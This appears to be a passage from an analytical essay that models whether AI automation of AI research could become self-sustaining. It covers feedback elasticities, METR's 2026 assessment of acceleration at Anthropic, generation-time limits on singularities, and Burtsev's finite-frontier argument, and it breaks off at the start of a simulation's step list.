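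The most important reply is that Amdahl's law treats the part of the work that can't be divided as fixed. A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was permanent or "just today's bottleneck". If better AI cuts that part from 5% of the work to 1%, the limit rises from 20-fold to 100-fold. Tadepalli's capability condition specifies how fast that part has to shrink. His main estimate is that it is shrinking fast enough, though this estimate is subject to the doubts about task length.

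Human judgement may not remain a bottleneck either. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Picking the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme, but it is the sort of supervision agents currently need from people.

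Duplicated work is harder to dismiss, because the available estimates of r come from human research, and people with different training and ideas probably duplicate each other less than copies of one model do. The standard model accounts for duplication through λ. If λ were half as large for AI researchers, r would also be half as large, and most software estimates would fall below the threshold.

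Lambert expects this period of "lossy self-improvement" to last a few years, and accepts that AI could become able to replace most remote workers during that time. His argument is therefore strongest against an explosion in the near future. Over a longer period, his argument depends on whether agents learn to divide up research and direct one another better than people can direct them now.

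## How strong the feedback is at AI companies in 2026

AI companies have automated only part of their research, so r alone does not measure how strong their feedback loop is today. A better algorithm speeds up the search for the next one only if it makes AI more capable and that added capability leads to more research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of these steps in September 2026. Their rough calculation implies that the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for acceleration to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

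### Three links

The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities:

- the returns to research, which are the r of the standard model
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable
- the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three elasticities is above 1. Under full automation, the second and third multiply to 1 in the standard model, so sustained acceleration requires r to be above 1. While people still do much of the work, those two can multiply to much less than 1, and progress can fizzle out even if r is 1.5.

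Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. They found that, among existing models, each extra point took about 17% more training compute, so doubling compute added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. In the formula, capability is the exponential of the ECI score, which makes the third elasticity 6.5.

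For the returns to research, they divide the growth of efficiency (threefold a year) by the growth of research effort (also about threefold), which gives 1. There is almost no evidence on the second elasticity, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

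### From 15% to 9%

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

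The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the figure taken literally would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, at four times their normal speed. The post argues that this is very unlikely. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed between February and April reported only 1.4- to twofold gains.

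The result also depends on r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, and research effort has been growing threefold, r is 2.1.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop if r is 1 | Strength of the loop if r is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9.1% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

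Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it assumes that engineers' productivity gains apply to research as a whole. If labour is a third of the research input and experiments are the rest, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. The strength of the loop is then 0.19 if r is 1, and 0.39 if r is 2.1.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gains probably came late in that period. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

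They also suggest a way to estimate the second elasticity without surveys. It should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by how much a point of capability is worth in extra copies of the AI. Older estimates put one ECI point at the equivalent of 15–30% more copies. By those estimates, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 0.15.

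No company publishes that share. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up coding-agent bills of $23,000 a day, while OpenAI puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day, at list prices. These figures leave out the cost of experiments, which is most of the budget.

The missing spending data also make the estimate of r less certain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research effort may therefore be more than tripling each year. If so, r is below 1 unless efficiency growth has also sped up. The third elasticity is the best measured, though its estimate would be wrong if better algorithms and more training compute don't have the same effect on capability.

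Two of the economists behind the calculation, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe it in a note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on one company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

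METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

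When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, counting only public models, the data could be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in the trend.

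METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

If training compute did not grow any faster, better algorithms and data must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's training compute had been growing fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold. Efficiency would now have to be growing about 28-fold a year for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, or about eightfold for them to rise 1.4 times as fast. Either Anthropic's algorithms are improving at an extraordinary rate or the test scores overstate the gains, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which.

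Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

The size of the acceleration still surprised some informed observers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

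### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff had carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the amount of automation on a six-level scale.

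"Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy on any task, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work. Claude rated its own contribution, and its share of the work may differ from its share of the progress. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, output would rise by only 35% even if the 26% that Claude led took no human time and the staff moved to the remaining 74%.

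OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents had a 46% success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. OpenAI also tracks lines of code, the number of experiments and a capability index. In an earlier post, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

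### Busier researchers and faster progress

Most of these figures measure activity inside the feedback loop, which can grow enormously without much effect on the next model. This is clearest for code. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review time became the main constraint. Code also varies in value, and agents may write a lot of code that nobody would have paid a person to write.

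A success rate on a fixed set of tasks is better evidence of what AI can do, but it doesn't measure how much those tasks matter. An agent that checks training runs perfectly saves researchers some tedious work. If they are waiting for a large experiment to finish, the next discovery may not come any sooner.

Time saved can also overstate how much value AI adds. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would have taken days by hand, but the dashboard may be worth little, since the researcher probably would never have built it without AI. METR therefore asked people in its survey how much more value they created with AI instead of how much faster they worked.

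Trials that measure speed directly may instead underestimate AI's benefit. METR (2026) found that its study of software developers probably did, because it was missing tasks on which the developers expected AI to help most, and probably also the keenest users of AI. Surveys of a company's own staff do not easily replace such trials. METR (2026) judged that one such survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

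Measuring the feedback loop would require comparing how much algorithmic progress a company makes with a more capable AI model and with a less capable one, while keeping staff, experiments and everything else the same.

### A faster pace or a pace that keeps rising

METR's doubling does not show that acceleration is self-sustaining, because a one-off boost would look the same in the first year. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 10 points a year and AI tools raise this to 20. If the tools give a one-off boost, the company may keep gaining 20 points a year, or fewer as ideas get harder to find. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the yearly gain rises above 20 the next year and keeps rising, even with the same staff and hardware.

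A feedback loop below the threshold can still double the pace of research while other inputs grow. If the strength is 0.56, from the 9% estimate, and growth in staff and experiments alone would double efficiency once a year, feedback multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − 0.56), as it does with growing hardware. The result is about 2.3 doublings a year. Research would be more than twice as fast as without AI, but it would slow if the company stopped adding people and chips.

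Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can thus produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found. METR's baseline period starts at about the same time, so Anthropic's acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

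Telling the two cases apart would take a series of measurements. If the gain in research productivity per ECI point keeps rising and passes the threshold, a temporary boost could become self-sustaining without any visible break in the trend.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, Naam argues that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but sees sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up that pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

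The difference from Cunningham and colleagues comes mostly from different assumptions about how much AI helps. If r is 1 and the other values stay the same, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a 1.3- to 1.6-fold gain in research productivity over the 16 points, rather than a fourfold gain. That is close to the lower end of METR's survey. Starting from a fourfold gain and counting labour as only a third of research also gives a gain in this range.

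METR's assessment, published six weeks after Naam's essay, suggests a larger effect. If scores rose 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which did not speed up, so AI must have made the research itself more than 1.6 times as fast. This is evidence against the weaker end of Naam's range if METR's guess about AI's share is roughly right.

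Conclusions from the shape of a progress curve also depend on the graph's scales. Each ECI point takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before. On a graph of points against compute, the curve keeps flattening, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line. Neither graph shows whether progress will fizzle out, because when r is 1, that depends on whether research effort also grows by about 17% with each point.

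The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. A steady 10 points a year on the ECI means steady exponential growth in effective compute, so the same progress looks linear when plotted as ECI scores but accelerating when plotted as effective compute. The product of the three elasticities avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues note that a different capability scale would change the figure of 6.5, but an offsetting change in the second elasticity would leave the product the same.

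If Naam's estimate is based on that product, it therefore can't be dismissed as an effect of scale. But the exponential growth in resources is weak support for the estimate, because even an explosive loop needs exponentially more research for each point, and in an explosion AI supplies that research fast enough. Naam accepts that the argument could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

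### Acceleration in some abilities and not others

The feedback loop depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, which is only one of the things people want AI to do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this "narrow" capability from the "broad" capability that makes AI useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithmic progress could run away while broad capability improved much more slowly.

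Broad capability will also accelerate only if the benefit it gets from better algorithms doesn't fade too quickly. Suppose the feedback through narrow capability is strong enough that a 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 1.2%. The growth rate of efficiency then rises by 0.2%. If the same 1% rise in efficiency also makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to further gains, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 0.1%, even though algorithms keep improving faster and faster.

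This could happen if AI became superhuman at optimising algorithms but still lacked the data to learn other work. The case could matter in practice because companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check. Such tasks are common in programming and mathematics but rare in work like judging a business plan or choosing a research direction. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

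The test data partly fit this view. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting on which companies had not focused their reinforcement learning. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real acceleration. METR's finding about Anthropic is also limited to well-specified tasks.

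*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that these gains may not carry over even to AI research. It cites a study in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents were good at building the software for their experiments but bad at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start again.

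If agents lack those skills, the narrow loop is also weaker, because better algorithms sometimes come from that kind of judgement. AI might then contribute mainly through growth spurts on the easily checked parts of training. But faster progress on narrow capabilities could also spread to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that, while trying to raise a test score, discovers an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Models could then use that algorithm to learn skills for which data are scarce.

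### The figures that would settle more of this

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish. The biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies and how they divide research spending among inputs, and in direct measures of what AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances.

| What researchers need to know | Data that companies could publish |
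|---|---|
| How fast efficiency is growing | Training compute for models released since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |
| How fast research effort is growing | Staff by role and seniority, spending on experiments and on running AI for research, and total research spending adjusted for prices |
| How much better AI helps research | Randomised trials of more capable models, AI's results on real training problems, and interviews with staff about its weaknesses |
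| Whether experiments are a bottleneck | Results from teams given random amounts of labour and compute |
| How strong the other loops are | Compute used after pretraining, spending on data, revenue, and how better models affect the cost of raising money |

The randomised trials would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would be directly relevant to how far extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

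Companies already have some of these figures. Anthropic showed METR its estimates of algorithmic progress but withheld them from the public, so commercial secrecy is at least as big an obstacle as the difficulty of measurement.

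## How the time each round takes limits the acceleration

In the standard model, a gain in efficiency speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, an AI company usually has to spend weeks or months training a new model before it gets the full benefit. Ord calls the time from one improved AI to the next the "generation time", a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In the Forethought paper, Ord shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date (a singularity) only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it cannot fall below some positive minimum, there is no singularity, but progress can still become extremely fast.

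### Faster than exponential but never infinite

The standard model has the form dA/dt = cA^p, and any p above 1 leads to a singularity. To find out whether this result depends on using a power of A, Ord lets the pace of progress be any positive function of efficiency:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

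t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity at a finite date only if this integral is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so a singularity occurs at t = 1. If f(A) = A, the time needed to reach level A is ln A, which has no upper limit. A then grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

The function A ln A lies between these two. It rises faster than A, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach level A increases as ln(ln A), which also has no upper limit, so A is finite at every date. Starting from 2, and with time in years, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

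Such growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's output rose with the logarithm of A. Ord accepts that a small amount of crowding, or ideas getting harder to find, would prevent this. Such growth is therefore possible but unlikely in models with continuous improvement.

### Rounds of fixed length

It becomes much more likely if improvement comes in separate rounds. Let Aₙ be the level after n rounds, so that

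Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every round takes six months, only four rounds fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after two years, as it is at any other date. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the levels after each round are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. With fixed rounds, A grows very fast but has no singularity, unlike in the continuous version of the equation.

The earlier example with r = 3 and no crowding shows how much difference this makes. Efficiency doubled in the first month and, under the formula, became infinite at 82 days. Suppose instead that the company can put its new algorithms to use only at the end of each month, so the number of AI researchers stays the same all month. Because r is 3, efficiency is the cube of cumulative research, with both starting at 1.

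| Month | Cumulative research at the end | Efficiency at the end | Doublings during the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 34 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,800 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 476 | 108 million | 15.9 |

The monthly rounds remove the infinity, but they delay a hundred-million-fold improvement by only a few months. The last row is hard to believe, because the AI researchers would have to find nearly 16 doublings' worth of improvements in a month without using any of them along the way. The model allows this because it sets no limit on how much a large workforce can discover at once. If each round could improve efficiency by at most a fixed percentage, rounds of fixed length would keep growth from being faster than exponential.

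### Rounds that keep getting shorter

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 years. Infinitely many rounds fit into two years, so A becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit.

The result is very different if no round can take less than a month.

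| Round | Length if rounds keep halving | Total time | Length with a one-month minimum | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 21 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 22.5 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 0.75 months | 23.25 months | 1 month | 23.5 months |
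| 10 | 17 hours | 23.98 months | 1 month | 28.5 months |
| 20 | 1 minute | Just under 24 months | 1 month | 38.5 months |

If each round takes at least a month and doubles efficiency, growth speeds up for almost two years and then stays at one doubling a month, or 4,096-fold a year. If each round instead adds a fixed amount, efficiency eventually grows linearly.

Ord's general result is that a singularity occurs exactly when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and A grows without limit as the rounds continue. The first requirement is called the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many stages.

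Rounds can shrink towards zero without meeting the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about 100 years.

How the conditions classify growth can therefore have little to do with how fast it looks. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four rounds, or about two years, but there is no singularity. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity, but A would rise by only about 14 in the first 13 years.

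Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can approach zero in practice. Some loops are quick, such as an AI rewriting the program around it in seconds, but each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Progress could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, then settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed until AI approaches some ceiling on its capabilities.

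### Solomonoff and Moravec

The idea that shorter rounds could produce an infinity long predates the recent economic models. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. Once AI systems did as much computer science as the whole human community, the halving time would fall to two years. The added computing power would then run more artificial scientists, who would shorten the halving time again.

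In Solomonoff's equations, c is the size of the computer science community (1 at the start), x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The constant a is 0.173, which gives the four-year halving time when c is 1. Together the equations make the growth of c depend on c², so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. If R is 1, enough to match the human community in a year at constant prices, c reaches infinity in less than five years. If R is 0.01, a hundredth of that spending, it takes between 21 and 22 years, which is less than five times as long.

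Like Ord, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He predicted that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within about 11 years of AI matching the human one, as long as new technologies kept making computing cheaper.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the point at which the singularity disappears. He supposed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, total power grows as the square of knowledge and a singularity follows, although Moravec had not expected one in this case.

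Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) gives double exponential growth without a singularity, while squaring the bracketed term produces one. If dx/dt is instead a power of x with an exponent above 1, bringing the exponent closer to 1 only postpones the singularity. Starting from x = 1, x becomes infinite at t = 1 if the exponent is 2 and at t = 100 if it is 1.01. Ord builds on these results, but treats the length of each round separately from the size of the improvement.

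### Whether training can keep getting shorter

Better algorithms can shorten the rounds by reducing the compute that training needs. In the 2025 Forethought report, Eth and Davidson imagine that training runs take two months and that training then becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of three to shorten its runs to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. They conclude that the need for training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

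In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining delays the acceleration. Without retraining, software has to improve by about five doublings before progress is twice as fast. With retraining, a company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so progress still accelerates, but somewhat more slowly. In a more extreme case, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

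The delay is longer if full automation arrives while training is still slow. Davidson's simulation begins with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the months until the model reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
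| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulation still reaches infinity because it retrains the AI continuously, with no minimum time before an improvement becomes useful. Ord's result shows how much the outcome depends on this assumption. Davidson also assumes that companies can still split training across many chips when they shorten it, and warns that retraining would cause a much longer delay if they can't.

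Developers have an economic reason to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. Epoch AI considers a developer with a fixed deadline. Starting later gives access to better technology but leaves less time to train. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at time T achieves effective compute proportional to L e^(g(T−L)), which is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and the cost-effectiveness of chips 1.35-fold, the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 1,000-fold a year, it would be about seven weeks.

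The formula sets no minimum length for a round, so economics alone would not stop the rounds from shrinking. A minimum would have to come from the work itself, such as training steps that must happen in sequence or tests that take time to run. Nobody knows how short that minimum is. Companies can also reduce a model's running costs and improve its prompts and the programs around it without retraining, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

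### More research during the same delay

A company that can't shorten its rounds could try to do more research in each one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that this has a limit. Burtsev's model has a threshold that corresponds to r = 1, above which a small extra gain grows from round to round.

When an extra improvement returns as a better AI after a delay of τ (tau), it can lead to at most r times as large a gain, in percentage terms. More researchers and hardware bring the process closer to this maximum, but they can't make the improvement return any sooner. The fastest possible rate of amplification is therefore

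(ln r)/τ

With an r of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.2-fold every six months, or 1.44-fold a year. The next table applies Burtsev's equation to Davidson and Houlden's middle values, which give an r of 1.2. It shows how much faster progress would be after a year if the initial rate of acceleration continued.

| Initial speed of progress | No delay | Six-month delay |
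|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 6% faster | 5% faster |
| Ten times that speed | 73% faster | 24% faster |
| 100 times that speed | About 240 times as fast | 40% faster |
| Unlimited | No limit | 44% faster |

At roughly today's speed of research, the delay in each round hardly matters. Once research is very fast, the delay becomes the main constraint, and only shortening it helps much. With a delay of one month, the limit would be almost ninefold a year.

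Burtsev's six-month delay is a plausible assumption rather than a measurement. The delay limits how quickly progress accelerates, so progress that is already fast can stay fast. Like delays in building hardware, it doesn't change the threshold.

### Training times and release dates in 2026

Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months would not be worthwhile at recent rates of progress, and frontier runs would reach that length around 2027 if the trend continued. Davidson put the typical frontier run at about three months in 2025.

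Figures for the newest models are scarce, but release dates are public, and releases have become much more frequent. A Nikkei analysis found that the average interval between new American and Chinese models had fallen to 44 days since April, a third of its earlier length, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026).

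Some of the faster pace of model releases comes from companies offering more kinds of model. Within Anthropic's Opus line, the intervals barely changed. Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 followed 60 days later. Commercial pressure also affects release dates. In one week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that everyone was speeding up, but partly attributed the timing to the end of the summer holidays, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026).

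The interval between releases can be much shorter than the generation time. Suppose a company starts work on a new model every month and each takes six months to finish. The company then releases a model every month, but the generation time is six months, because lessons from the model it releases in January can first be used in a model it starts that month and finishes in July.

The length of the final training run doesn't measure the whole loop either, since Denain and Wu describe that run as only the last step. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a public announcement, though a company can use the model for its own research in the meantime. The public record therefore shows faster releases, but not whether the generation time is falling. Ord suggests requiring companies to report the generation time, with separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement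 learning.

### What measured returns can show

Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the entire curve, and researchers can measure only part of it. Suppose an AI's capabilities grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, capabilities grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. In a standard model with constant exponents, however, the same three months would be the start of a singularity.

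Even a precise measurement of the elasticity would not be enough to determine whether there will be a singularity. If dA/dt = A ln A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which is 1.14 at A = 1,000. This is well above the threshold of 1, yet growth at this rate never produces a singularity. If dA/dt = A^1.01, there is a singularity even though the elasticity is only 1.01. An elasticity below the threshold doesn't rule out a singularity either, because the elasticity could rise later.

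Researchers can draw a conclusion about infinity only by assuming a form for the curve, as the standard model does by keeping λ and β constant. Measured returns are still useful, because an elasticity above 1 shows that the feedback speeds up progress over the range measured, though not how long this will last. Ord counts such a measurement as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time could fall.

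The choice of capability measure matters less for a singularity than for ordinary acceleration. If A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100%. Ord similarly warns that METR's time horizon could become infinite while an AI still lacks abilities that METR's tasks don't test.

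### Ten years of progress in each year

Growth can be dangerously fast without a singularity. A constant tenfold speed-up does not change the shape of the growth curve, but efficiency that had been tripling every year would rise about 59,000-fold a year.

Ord expects such a speed-up to help AI development more than it helps safety research, decisions inside companies or society's ability to respond. Each new model could also be a larger jump from the last, leaving less time to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A competitor three months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as used to take two and a half years, which could let one company pull far ahead.

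If each round took at least a month, progress could still run at ten times its ordinary pace. Each monthly round would need to deliver ten months of ordinary progress, or about a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency.

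## How large an acceleration could get before it ends

Software efficiency has some limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert. If r stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would pass any limit, so r must eventually fall below 1. The size of an acceleration depends on how much progress happens before then. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress at least ten years into one. Both figures depend heavily on a guess about how far away the limits are.

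### What could stop the gains

The final limit on the acceleration is the best algorithm that a given stock of hardware could run. Nobody knows how good that algorithm is, so forecasters have to assume a range. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, includes an "algorithmic progress limit", the largest possible improvement over the algorithms of 2023.

AI companies could run out of ways to improve the current approach of training large neural networks long before software in general reaches its limit. Progress would then slow until someone found a different approach with a higher limit.

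Data could also run short, and better algorithms still need it. Companies trained their early language models on text that people had already written, but Davidson and Houlden note that AI developers may now have to use a lot of compute to produce good data. A doubling of effective compute would then improve capabilities less than it used to.

Near any of these limits, r falls. If r starts above 1, doublings get shorter until it reaches 1 and then get longer, so efficiency follows an S-curve on a logarithmic scale.

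### Burtsev's finite frontier

Burtsev proves that growth of this kind has to stop amplifying itself before it reaches a finite limit. In the model, capability (x) is the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, and X is its limit. Apart from any help from AI, the productivity of research falls in proportion to

(1 − x/X)^h

where h sets how quickly research gets harder. A small gain in capability lowers productivity at a proportional rate of h/(X − x), which grows without limit as x approaches X. The same gain raises productivity at a rate g, because better AI does better research. The ratio of these two effects plays the part of r:

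g(X − x)/h

The ratio falls to zero at the limit unless g also grows without bound. For example, if X is 1, h is 2 and g is 6, the ratio is 1.5 when capability is halfway to the limit. It falls to the threshold of 1 at two thirds of the way and to 0.3 at nine tenths.

Burtsev supposes that AI matches people across a broad range of tasks at x = 0.5 and far surpasses them at x = 0.8. Getting from the first level to the second takes 72 years without feedback from AI, and 53 years with feedback too weak ever to cross the threshold. With g close to 6, the transition takes 2.7 years, although the ratio drops below 1 partway through. With g close to 15, the transition takes less than half a year, and the ratio is still above 1 at the higher level.

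These values are illustrations, not forecasts. The proof shows that self-amplification must end if the limit is finite, but not when. A new type of AI could also raise X and start another explosion, so there might be several.

### The simulation, step by step

Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how much progress a single burst would contain. Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company's hardware stays fixed from then on. The program repeats four steps:

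1. Software doubles.
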